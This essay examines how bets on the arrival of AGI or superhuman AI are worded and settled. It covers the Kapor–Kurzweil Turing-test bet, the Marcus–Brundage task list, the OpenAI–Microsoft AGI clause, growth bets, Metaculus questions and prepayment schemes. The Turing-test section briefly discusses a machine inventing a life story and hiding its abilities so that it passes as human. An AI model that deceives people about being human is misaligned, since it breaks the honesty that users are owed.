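On Manifold's *AGI When?*, a play-money market with a similar criterion, one trader argues that Kapor would not violate the spirit of the bet if he won because the machine was too clever to seem human. Someone had suggested otherwise, but the trader says Kapor's argument was specifically about how hard it is to imitate a person. The trader adds that Turing's test is deliberately biased against machines so that a pass leaves no doubt.

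This reply is convincing. Under the rules, the computer should respond in as human a way as possible and may invent a life history. A system that understands people well should know to hide its speed at arithmetic. Kurzweil could still argue that failing a computer for being too clever defeats Turing's purpose. That is one of the grounds for changing the rules, but Kapor would have to agree.

Other traders on Manifold doubt that a suitable machine will ever take the test, because developers train their models not to pose as people. One sold his shares for this reason. Another thinks nobody will train an AI to lie that well, so Kurzweil should lose under the terms of the bet, though either man might concede first.

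Kurzweil's chances seem better than that. He can choose the computer, and GPT-4.5 passed for human in most of its five-minute chats after only being told to play a character. Fooling a determined judge for two hours is much harder, but Kurzweil needs only one willing developer, or a model with public weights that someone can retrain. He can also call for early sessions if he raises the money, although the foundation doesn't have to run more than two before the final one in 2029.

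Kurzweil has not tried to win on a technicality. When some people said the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test in 2014, he found it lacking and published a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims. In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's test in time. A few months earlier, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave a 60% chance that the foundation would declare him the winner.

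The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, inside or outside the body, presumably to stop judges and foils from consulting a computer. By 2029 the committee may have to decide whether a person who has relied on chatbots for years still qualifies.

The bet's weakest point is that its result may no longer change many minds. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a Cambridge announcement about an article in Science, notes that researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. A bettor who commits to one test for decades risks people losing interest in what it measures.

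### A list of tasks and a panel

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made their bet on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus later said the odds reflect Brundage's confidence rather than any doubts Marcus has. Each man has promised to donate his stake even if he wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities.

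The list grew out of a $100,000 bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022, after Musk predicted AGI by 2029. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) recounts that other experts joined and raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk did not reply. The bet required an AI to do three of five tasks. Four of them are on the 2024 list, which leaves out the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because it needs a robot.

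The standard has risen since 2022. An AI that could follow films, discuss novels and turn proofs into formal code, but do nothing else on either list, would have counted as AGI then and would now complete only three of the eight tasks required. Marcus took the extra tasks from a later essay about matching leading humans, so the new test is not just a harder version of the old one.

Neither bettor appears to have published a running tally. For each task, the table gives the closest result, or the trial the judges would need where a general benchmark provides too little evidence.

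| Task | Closest result, or trial needed |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Trial on a film released after the AI's training |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Trial on a newly published novel |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of New York Times quality, with nothing invented | Trial with fact-checkers |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it | GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are short |
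| Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | GPT-5.2's 70.9% wins or ties on GDPval, where briefs are one task among many |
| Build over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Trial, because the large formal proofs of 2026 came from experts |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Blind comparison with prizewinning books |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Blind comparison with prizewinning screenplays |
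| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | The Riemann proof, though Alpöge chose the approach |
| Turn proofs from the literature into formal code | Axiom's claimed proof of the classification of finite simple groups |

The last four tasks demand the ability of the most proficient people. An AI can miss only two of the ten tasks, so it must do at least two of these four even if it does the other six. One reader who commented on the terms that Marcus and Brundage published objected that the books, screenplays and discoveries verge on superintelligence. This high standard makes the list more useful to both believers and doubters than most definitions of AGI, although an AI that writes a Pulitzer-calibre book has only matched the best authors.

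Formal proofs look like the most promising of the four. But after a discussion between Ernest Davis, who framed the task, and the mathematician Daniel Litt, the terms require an AI to succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. In OpenAI's October release, the code for about 38 of 290 papers didn't state the main theorem. An AI that failed at that rate would get all 20 right only about 6% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the bet leaves out papers that depend on much unformalised mathematics. The terms allow some extra background reading, but the bettors had not yet announced how many pages.

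A task counts if a system could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it, so Brundage can't lose just because nobody thought automating obituaries would be profitable. The AI can't be ten separate systems, but its developers may adapt it somewhat to each task. The judges, whom both men must accept, may consult anyone, take months and rule on how general the system is.

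The terms leave the judges a lot to decide. A reader pointed out that they don't require an AI to succeed repeatedly, so a single lucky result might count. Ten person-weeks is about 400 hours, enough to read 50 novels at eight hours each. If each draft had a 2% chance of being of Pulitzer calibre, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 was. The judges would then have to decide whether an AI that needs a person to find its best draft has worked with "little or no human involvement". Another reader noted that 10,000 lines of code could be an operating system's core or a copy of a blogging site, and that the first is much harder to write.

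Broad discretion lets the judges deal sensibly with such cases. When asked how an AI should answer a question that a film leaves open, Marcus said he would accept "hard to say", with considerations in each direction. But one reasonable panel could count seven completed tasks and another eight, and a bettor who lost by one task would blame the panel.

### An expert panel for OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, a commercial contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also depended on whether AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which was too vague for a contract. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined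 it instead as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Apple earns roughly that much in a year, mostly from phones, so this proxy measured business success more than intelligence.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare early and Microsoft a reason to object. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032 regardless of verification. The announcement included neither the experts' names nor a criterion for them to apply.

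The panel seems to have nothing left to decide. In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged. But on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which the payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, which is clearly right for the payments. The announcement doesn't mention the panel, and the full contract isn't public, so the procedure may still be in the contract.

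With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies tried a broad definition, then a profit figure, then a panel, and finally replaced the condition with fixed dates. The believer and the doubter can't replace their condition with a date, because their bet is about whether AI becomes superhuman. They have an advantage over the companies, though, because neither of them can trigger the result by making an announcement.

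### One trusted person

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, accepted $1,000 in advance from someone who doubted that AGI would arrive by 2030. He will pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if it doesn't. Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, will decide whether convincing evidence of a working AGI exists by then.

The terms give Kumar guidelines, some of them demanding. The AI should equal or outperform any human in virtually every relevant field, at least in principle, so it doesn't fail just because it lacks a robot body. It should turn vague instructions into tasks and complete them, and solve difficult open math problems unlike anything in its training data. It should also reason about causes at least as well as people do and withstand hostile questioning better than they do. This standard is called AGI, but it is close to what the believer means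 by superhuman.

Joint work like the Riemann proof probably wouldn't have satisfied Kumar, and hostile questions might expose a weakness like KataGo's.

Kumar may also add or drop guidelines as people learn more about intelligence. In most bets it would be foolish to accept a criterion that can change, but here neither bettor can change it. If a developer trained a system to satisfy every guideline without making it generally capable, Kumar could rule that it didn't count, whereas it would pass a fixed test.

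The drawback is that nobody can predict how Kumar would decide a close case. If he finds the evidence strong but not quite convincing, Kokotajlo pays. Kokotajlo also pays if a company has built an AGI but kept it secret. The terms don't name a substitute, so if Kumar fell ill or lost interest, the bettors would have to rely on their promise to renegotiate in good faith. They also wrote the decision date as "6/7/2030", which means 7 June to an American and 6 July to most other people. The difference is unlikely to matter, but a major model could be released between the two dates.

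### An official statistic

Settling the growth bets of August 2026 requires almost no judgment. They use the Bureau of Economic Analysis series A939RX for US real GDP per capita, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. There are three separate bets, each at 4:1. William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Benjamin Moll's $40,000, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. The bets remain open until a quarter meets the condition or the bureau publishes its first estimate for the end of 2033. No third party holds the money, so the winners must rely on the losers to pay in order to protect their reputations.

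Because the 15% threshold applies to growth over the previous peak, a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell by 10% and then grew by 15%, it would be only 3.5% above its old peak. The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems, because billions of artificial "people" would lower output per head.

AI could become superhuman without growth ever reaching this 15% threshold. If output per person grew by 14% a year for seven years, it would end up two and a half times as high, and the fast-growth side would still lose. On Metaculus, the median forecast for average world growth in the fifth year after AGI is 7.4%, and the range shown extends only to 11.6%. These forecasts are for world growth rather than US growth per person, and only 35 people had made one, but most of them evidently think AGI could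 arrive without a 15% year.

GDP also misses some of what a superhuman AI might do. It counts what people pay for, so an AI that gave excellent medical advice to everyone for free would add little to it directly. If patients then spent less on doctors, GDP could even fall.

The threshold could also be met without superhuman AI. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets and profits there. A change that large is much less likely in an economy the size of the United States. More plausibly, AI of ordinary professional ability could become cheap enough to use everywhere. Millions of AI accountants and programmers might produce a boom even if the best human in each profession were still better than all of them.

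The statistic suits MacAskill and Moll's bet because they disagreed about growth. It would be a mistake for the believer and the doubter to use it, because although it is easy to read and hard for either side to manipulate, it is a poor measure of whether AI has surpassed us.

### A forecasting site's question

Metaculus collects forecasts, not bets, but bettors can use its questions as ready-made criteria. It has one question on the first "weakly general" AI system and another on the first "general" one. The weaker question originally had a more ambitious title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the middle column below lists the conditions it had at that time. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the conditions of the stronger Metaculus question.

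| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to | An average of 90% on the exam questions in MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Problem-solving | The 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each |
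| Another ability | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari |

Both questions require a single system that can meet all the conditions and is integrated enough to explain what it is doing. A public demonstration settles either question, as does a confident, credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the conditions. The stronger question can also go to its author and two AI experts he chooses, who decide by majority vote. Under the early version of the weaker question, disputes went to a similar group.

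In the year to late October 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved only slightly, from 17 October 2027 to 3 September 2027, on the question by Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The median for general AI became more than two and a half years earlier, moving from June 2033 to 8 November 2030.

The range for the weaker question began on 23 September 2026, a month before the date of those forecasts. If it runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as is usual on Metaculus, forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had already appeared. The range for general AI ended in October 2036, which on the same assumption implies roughly a 75% chance that it arrives before the example bet falls due. This gives the believer only limited support, because some humans can meet every condition on the list, so a system could meet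 them all without being superhuman.

Some of the conditions no longer work well. The question on weakly general AI allows no more than nine SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen many more. A system that can prove new theorems might therefore fail the mathematics condition. The Loebner contest no longer runs, so someone has to judge what would have won it. The stronger question also requires a robot that can build a toy car, so an AI that exceeds the best scientists could still fail to qualify.

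Critics of the weaker question worry that a system that clearly isn't generally intelligent might technically meet the conditions, which would favour people who expect AGI soon. They also worry that the wording could be so ambiguous that the question never resolves, which would favour the sceptics. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the stronger question won't deserve to be called AGI. That market is tiny, and its creator will resolve it based on their own feeling about the system. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains more broadly that people on prediction markets and Metaculus constantly game the resolution criteria.

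The developers' statement looks like the weakest part. A general announcement like Greg Brockman's in September wouldn't address any of the four listed conditions. If a company made a specific claim about all four, Metaculus would have to decide whether it was credible, given the company's commercial interest in making it.

A third question comes closest to the example bet. It asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and "superintelligent" AI, which must do anything that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best human in each field, including sport and cooking. The median was 28.1 months, with a range from about 8 to 117. Adding that median to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, so superintelligence would arrive ten months before general AI. Medians of different questions don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered this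 one, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Even so, forecasters are very unlikely to have had the same ordering of abilities in mind across these questions. Any dispute about when weakly general AI arrived would also affect a bet based on this question.

Dates from different sites also need care, because an average year can differ from a median year. Manifold's copy of the general-AI question has shown an "expected" year of 2036, which is an average over all possible years. A trader on *AGI When?* was puzzled that the market displayed 2031 although the years up to 2029 added up to 62%. If AGI had a 60% chance of arriving in 2029 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2045, the average would be about 2035, but the median would be 2029. An even-odds bet with a deadline depends on the total chance that AGI arrives before that date, which neither figure gives by itself.

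### The same AI under each method

The five methods could disagree about the same machine. Suppose that by December 2036 an AI outperforms the best specialist at every cognitive task, but its developer forbids it to pose as a person, and regulators keep it out of most workplaces and robots. In another future, the best AI is only as good as a competent professional, but it is a flawless conversationalist, works well in robots and is so cheap that the economy booms. The believer should win in the first case and lose in the second. If the bettors had copied each method with a deadline of 2036, these would be the likely results:

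| Method | Brilliant but barely used | Ordinary but everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Kapor and Kurzweil's test | Doubter | Believer |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Believer | Doubter |
| Kumar's judgement | Believer | Doubter |
| 15% growth in a year | Doubter | Believer |
| Metaculus's general AI | Doubter, unless a robot demonstration takes place | Believer |

These cases are extreme, and if AI becomes both brilliant and widely used, the believer would probably win under every method. But the cases show why the doubter might want a GDP criterion and the believer a panel, even if both claim to want only clarity. The methods that give the right answer in these cases rely on people who can look at all the evidence, and the loser has to trust those people. It is also hard to recruit a panel that may deliberate for months over a $1,000 bet, though a mutual friend might judge it for free.

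## What do ten years do to a bet, and how can its terms allow for it?

Even with a judge both sides trust, a ten-year bet can run into problems with the money and the tests. By 2036 the winner of the example bet may have little use for $1,000, the loser may be unable or unwilling to pay, and tests that look demanding in 2026 may be obsolete or known to be faulty. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's April 2022 offer had most of these problems, and both men conceded within two years.

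They listed seven events, including high scores on three benchmarks, an Olympiad gold medal and a robot that could do the dishes. They offered to bet that no more than one would happen by a set date. The odds were even for 1 January 2026 and 3:1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. A reader called Tomás B. took the first bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, risking $1,500 to win $500.

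### What is a payment in 2036 worth?

If Helm-Burger won, he would gain 33% over nearly eight years, or about 3.7% a year. A commenter on *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* called that return measly, because an index fund would probably do better. At 7% a year, $1,500 grows to about $2,580 in eight years, while winning the bet would leave him with $2,000. This comparison assumes he had to set the $1,500 aside. If both sides only promise to pay, each can invest the money until the deadline, but each must trust the other to still have it.

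Someone who expects AI to change the world has a further reason to dislike late payment, because by then AI may have killed everyone or made everyone so rich that the winnings hardly matter. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who is twice as rich. On that assumption, if superhuman AI would make the believer ten times richer, winning $1,000 would be worth only as much to her as $100 is now. Losing would cost her the full $1,000, because she would be no richer than she is today. She would need to be 91% sure of winning to accept even odds.

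Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply similar reasoning to whole economies. People who expect AI to bring either death or great wealth should save less and borrow more, which would push up interest rates. Real interest rates (those after inflation) on 30- to 50-year loans are low, so either investors don't expect such AI soon or they are making a mistake that will cost them a lot of money.

### Paying the pessimist first

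In 2012 the economist Garett Jones suggested a solution, which *[link] Betting on bad futures* explains using Alice, who thinks the world is about to end, and Bob, who doesn't. Bob pays Alice now, she enjoys the money while she can, and she pays him back with a profit if the world is still there at the deadline.

In 2017, Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI wouldn't end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan is right. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan calls this primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

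Greg Colbourn accepted similar terms in 2026 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Caplan paid him $250 and gets $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. If Caplan could otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, his $250 would grow to about $300 in just under four years, so the bet is worth making if his chance of being repaid is at least 300/500, or 60%. Repayment also depends on Colbourn's not defaulting. If Caplan thought there was a 10% chance of default, he would need a 67% chance that the world survives.

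For Colbourn, the bet is like a loan at about 20% a year after inflation, which he needn't repay if the world ends. When he made a similar €10,000 bet in 2024, critics told him to borrow from a bank at a lower rate. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that he wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said. Both are good reasons to make the bet, but they make its odds weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is.

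The main weakness of prepayment is that the person paid up front may default. Someone who expects the world to end before the deadline has little reason to save for repayment. Requiring security would remove the benefit of being paid early, because if Colbourn had to lock away $500 to receive $250, he would have less money to spend than before the bet. He looked into pledging his house for the 2024 bet, but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. So Caplan depends on Colbourn's honesty and concern for his reputation.

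The believer and the doubter could prepay too. The doubter could pay $614 now, which would grow to $1,000 in ten years at 5% a year after inflation, and get $2,000 in today's money if the believer is wrong. He would break even at a 50% chance of winning, the same as with equal stakes paid in 2036, or at 56% if he thought the believer had a one-in-ten chance of defaulting.

### What Long Bets charges for certainty

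Long Bets, a service of the Long Now Foundation, avoids default by holding both stakes until the bet ends. *The Million Dollar Long Bet* recounts that Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded Long Bets in 2002 to encourage responsible prediction. Each side stakes at least $200 at even odds, and the foundation invests the money. The winner's chosen charity gets both stakes and half of the investment growth. According to *The Rules of Long Bets*, the foundation keeps the other half.

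Tying up the stakes for ten years is expensive. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) works through a bet of $1,000 a side with investments growing at 7% a year. The winner's charity would get about $2,967, whereas $1,000 invested for the charity without a bet would have grown to about $1,967. A bettor therefore needs a 66% chance of winning for the charity to gain on average. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* assumes that the foundation holding the stakes invests cautiously and the bettors' money earns only 3%. The break-even chance for ten years is then 73%, and beyond about 18 years even a bettor who is certain to win would do better to invest the money for the charity.

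Suppose the believer gives herself a 60% chance of winning and the doubter gives her 40%. They disagree enough for a private bet at even odds, but each would expect a bet through Long Bets to leave their charity worse off. By February 2017 the service had registered only 29 bets, and apart from Warren Buffett's million-dollar bet against hedge funds, their stakes came to $41,800. Buffett didn't leave his own stake in the foundation's fund. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* recommends closing the service. That seems too harsh, because two strangers may gladly pay for the security it offers, even though it is a poor way to raise money for charity.

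### Markets and early settlement

Traders in a prediction market don't have to trust one particular person, but they still have to tie up money. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) gives the example of a trader who can buy a contract for 50 cents and thinks it is worth 60. She expects to gain ten cents whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, a bond paying 4% would earn her about 11 cents on the same money, without the risk.

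When traders stay away for this reason, prices tend to drift towards 50%. Buying a contract at 20 cents ties up 20 cents, while betting against it ties up 80. People who think the price is too low are therefore more likely to trade than people who think it is too high, which raises the price. So if the market price implies a 20% chance of superhuman AI by 2036, traders may believe the chance is lower.

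Two of the largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, now pay interest on open positions. Maresca tested this policy with AI models as traders. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years distorted prices by 0.72 percentage points, and paying interest restored about 83% of the lost accuracy. Researchers had earlier found distortions of 4.7 to 10.9 points in trades between people. AI traders may behave more rationally than people, and neither result covers a ten-year wait.

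The two sides could also settle early. Besiroglu, writing as Tamay (2022), proposed in *Tamay's Shortform* that both bettors report their current odds to an intermediary every few years. If they agree to stop, they divide the money according to the average of the two reports. Suppose that in 2031 the believer reports 70% and the doubter 40%, for an average of 55%. If each staked $1,000 at even odds, the bet is now worth $100 to the believer, so the doubter pays her $100. To discourage exaggeration, each must accept a further bet at the odds they reported.

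One reader objected that money could change hands even if nobody had learned anything. If the believer's true estimate was 90% from the start and the doubter's was 45%, the average is 67.5% and the doubter owes $350 at the first review. Another reader thought it better to bet on near-term events that the two sides forecast differently. That is sound advice when such events exist, but Yudkowsky and Christiano's Olympiad bet shows how hard they can be to find.

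### How the tests of 2022 aged

Barnett and Besiroglu thought their seven events would be trivial for AGI and very easy for an AI a few steps short of it. Barnett later reviewed them one by one and was shocked by his own reasoning on almost all of them.

| Condition | What went wrong, or may yet |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU | Guessing scores 25%, so 80% requires less skill than it seems. GPT-4 averaged 86.4%, but an average doesn't show that it passed all 57 tasks. |
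| Over 90% on MATH, without a calculator | Barnett later estimated that about 80% of these competition problems needed only routine working. |
| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems | Incorrect programs could pass all the tests. |
| Olympiad gold medal | Barnett came to think that it was easier than he had supposed. |
| A training run costing $1 billion, or using 10^30 operations | Computing was already doubling every six months, and would easily have passed the threshold if that had continued. |
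| A robot that reliably does the dishes | Barnett still thought this one sound, but in a dispute the robot's own makers would be asked for their verdict. |
| Under one major Tesla mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than this in a lifetime, and only a report from Tesla could satisfy the condition. |

By 2025, AI had apparently met the benchmark and mathematics conditions, while the ones about the robot and the car still stood.

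The MATH condition shows how a test can look harder than it is. The best published score was only 6.9%, but it came from a version of GPT-2, already an old and small model. Barnett had relied on descriptions of the problems and examples in blog posts. He downloaded the full set only after a much better score appeared, and found questions that ordinary mathematical software could answer. The offer also excluded any model that had trained on the test questions, and there is now significant evidence that MATH problems got into training data. A stubborn bettor could have used that clause to dispute almost any result.

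Requiring two events out of seven gave less protection than it appeared to. If each event has a 20% chance of happening and they are independent, there is a 42% chance that at least two happen. If they tend to happen together, that chance is lower, but no bettor knows by how much.

People can also use a test for years before discovering that it is faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. If a bet had required a score of 90%, an AI could have failed despite solving every problem correctly, or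 passed by memorising the expected answers.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, needed corrections too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems and left 43 in Tier 4, the hardest tier, which originally had 50. A bettor who had written "90% on FrontierMath Tier 4" in 2025 would have had to argue over which version counted. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, but by September 2026 Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

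### Late discoveries and missing organisers

An AI may have an ability before anyone knows about it. One of the people who bet against Barnett pointed out that much of the improvement on MATH came from better prompts and cleaner data, so earlier models were probably more capable than their scores indicated. A company could also build a superhuman AI in 2035 and use it secretly until 2039, by which time the doubter would have won a bet he should have lost. To prevent this, the terms need one deadline for the AI to exist and a later one for the evidence to appear.

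Over ten years, the source that was supposed to supply the evidence may disappear. *A bet for Samo Burja* stakes $1,000 against $100 on AGI within five years and uses a Metaculus question as the criterion. If Metaculus shuts down or rewrites the question, the bettors have no agreed way to settle. If the doubter wins by default, this hurts the believer more, because she needs both the AI to arrive and the website to survive. *The AI Bookie*, a magazine column about bets between AI researchers, discourages wagers that depend too much on one institution or person.

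Yudkowsky's terms with Caplan cover several such failures. If the government abandons the price index or the index becomes "totally bogus", the two men will agree on another or ask a third party to choose. Caplan's heirs can collect, and Yudkowsky's main heir must pay if the inheritance exceeds $200. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes another bet, running to 2044, in which Caplan judges world output himself instead of relying on official figures. This works only because Karnofsky trusts Caplan to rule against himself.

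No list of precautions is complete, so bettors also need a way to amend the terms. In November 2016 Caplan bet an anonymous reader that Donald Trump wouldn't leave office early. The terms covered resignation and removal, but Caplan noticed on rereading that they omitted death, and the two agreed to add it (Econlib, 2017). Agreeing would have been much harder if Trump had already died.

### One price, two beliefs

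Because a criterion is only a proxy, the odds on it combine a belief about AI with a belief about the proxy. Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 50% chance by 2036. They think a panel would declare the criterion met in 95% of the worlds where such AI exists, and in 30% of those where it doesn't. Ignoring the wait for payment, a contract that pays $1 if the panel says yes is worth

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625

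or 62.5 cents. An observer who read that price as a forecast of superhuman AI would be 12.5 points too high.

Someone with a different view of AI could arrive at the same price. Suppose they put superhuman AI at 80%, and expect the panel to recognise it 75% of the time if it arrives and to declare it 12.5% of the time if it doesn't. Their price is also 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.125, or 62.5 cents. The two people therefore have nothing to bet on, even though they disagree by 30 points about AI. People who agree about AI could also end up betting against each other because they disagree about the panel.

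The same numbers determine how informative the result will be. On the first person's figures, if the panel says yes, the chance that superhuman AI exists is 0.475/0.625, or 76%. If better terms cut the rate of false declarations from 30% to 10%, the fair price falls to 52.5 cents and the chance after a yes rises to 90%.

An argument about the 2022 offer came from mixing up these two beliefs. Barnett and Besiroglu were answering a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI was entering its final, dangerous stage. One critic objected that a person who believed this had no reason to take a bet that needed a 75% chance of success. Barnett replied that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so that person should think them much more likely than 30%. Both had a point. If the post had a 30% chance of being right, and at least two events would happen in 95% of the worlds where it was, they would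 also have to happen in 66% of the other worlds for the overall chance to reach 75%.

Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning. Even after conceding, he did not expect the world to change within a few years. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved only from about 2070 to 2047.

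### Terms for the example bet

The believer and the doubter could replace their single sentence with these terms. All amounts are in 2026 dollars, adjusted for inflation when paid.

1. The believer wins if one AI system that exists by 31 December 2036 outperforms leading human specialists in at least nine of ten areas, and at least equals an average professional in the tenth.
2. The areas are proving theorems, writing software, diagnosing illness, forecasting events, learning unfamiliar games, designing experiments, engineering design, legal argument, writing prose, and completing freelance projects that take a person at least a week.
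3. The specialists must be among the best in the world in their area. They may work alone or in teams of up to five, with any tools except AI models.
4. Each area needs at least 100 tasks. Their authors must write them after the AI's training has ended and keep them from its makers until the test.
5. The AI leads in an area if it does better than the specialists on at least 60% of the tasks and makes serious errors no more often than they do. Where the world supplies a result, such as a checked proof or a forecast that comes true, that result decides. Otherwise, other specialists compare the work without knowing who produced it. Deliberate attacks on the AI's weaknesses don't count.
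6. The AI gets the same time as the specialists and may cost up to ten times their fee, at the prices of the day. It may use many copies of itself and any harness that its makers finished before the tasks were written. Nobody may retrain it between areas or help it once it has received a task.
7. A panel of three decides by majority. Each bettor names one member and two successors, and those two members choose the third, who also names two successors. If a list runs out, the remaining members choose a replacement. They may rely on any published trials that meet these terms.
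8. Evidence counts if it appears by 31 December 2038.
9. If trials are missing, or something happens that the terms don't cover, each member states a probability that the believer's claim is true. The believer then repays $2,000 multiplied by one minus the average.
10. The doubter pays the believer $307 now and $392 at the end of 2031, or sooner if the panel rules for her sooner. She repays $2,000 in January 2037 unless the panel has ruled for her. If it does so later, the doubter returns the money.

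Both may amend the terms in writing at any time, as Marcus and Brundage did when a mathematician objected to one of their tasks.

The 60% threshold makes it unlikely that an AI no better than the specialists would win the bet by luck. Such an AI would reach the threshold in any one area about 3% of the time, and would almost never do so in nine. An AI with a true win rate of 70% across comparisons would reach it in at least nine areas about 99% of the time. At a true rate of 65%, this falls to about 64%, so the doubter could still win by chance against an AI that is only moderately better than the best people.

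A thousand comparisons with leading specialists would cost far more than the bet is worth, so the panel may use trials that others run for their own reasons. The cost limit is a multiple of a human fee because a fixed dollar figure would soon become outdated. Excluding deliberate attacks favours the believer, so a doubter who remembers KataGo might refuse or ask for better odds in return.

At 5% a year, each of the doubter's two payments grows to $500 by the end of 2036, so he still breaks even at a 50% chance of winning if he trusts the believer to pay. Splitting the payment limits what he can lose if she disappears in the first five years. If he stops paying, she keeps the first payment and owes nothing. Under the ninth term, if the three members say 50%, 60% and 70%, she repays 40% of $2,000, or $800. In a close case, both sides then lose some money, rather than one side losing everything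 over a single disputed task.

### Three versions of 2036

In the first, a company finishes a superhuman AI in October 2036 and tells nobody. The panel has no evidence by January, so the believer repays $2,000. In 2038 the company publishes trials in which the AI leads in all ten areas, and records proving that the system hasn't changed since 2036. The panel rules for the believer and the doubter returns the money, which he would have wrongly kept if the bet had only one deadline.

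In the second, cheap AI is everywhere and the economy is booming. The AI beats the best specialists at proofs, software, forecasting and games but only matches average professionals in the other six areas. The believer may feel that she foresaw the decade better than the doubter did, but he wins because four areas are too few and the bet doesn't count economic growth.

In the third, an AI is better than every specialist in all ten areas, but the panel rules against it. The AI leads clearly in the five areas where proofs, working programs, later diagnoses, events and game scores decide the result. In the other five, specialists compare its work with their best colleagues' work and usually prefer their colleagues'. They think its experiments test the wrong thing, its bridges are unsafe and its legal arguments miss the point. Each area has its 100 comparisons and the results are clear, so the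 rule for ambiguous cases doesn't apply and the doubter collects $2,000.

Twenty years later, engineers build one of the rejected bridges and discover the AI was right. A later deadline for evidence would have helped only if somebody had been willing to build the bridge sooner. The terms could let the panel overrule the specialists, but its three members would then have to recognise good work that the best people in the field had wrongly rejected.
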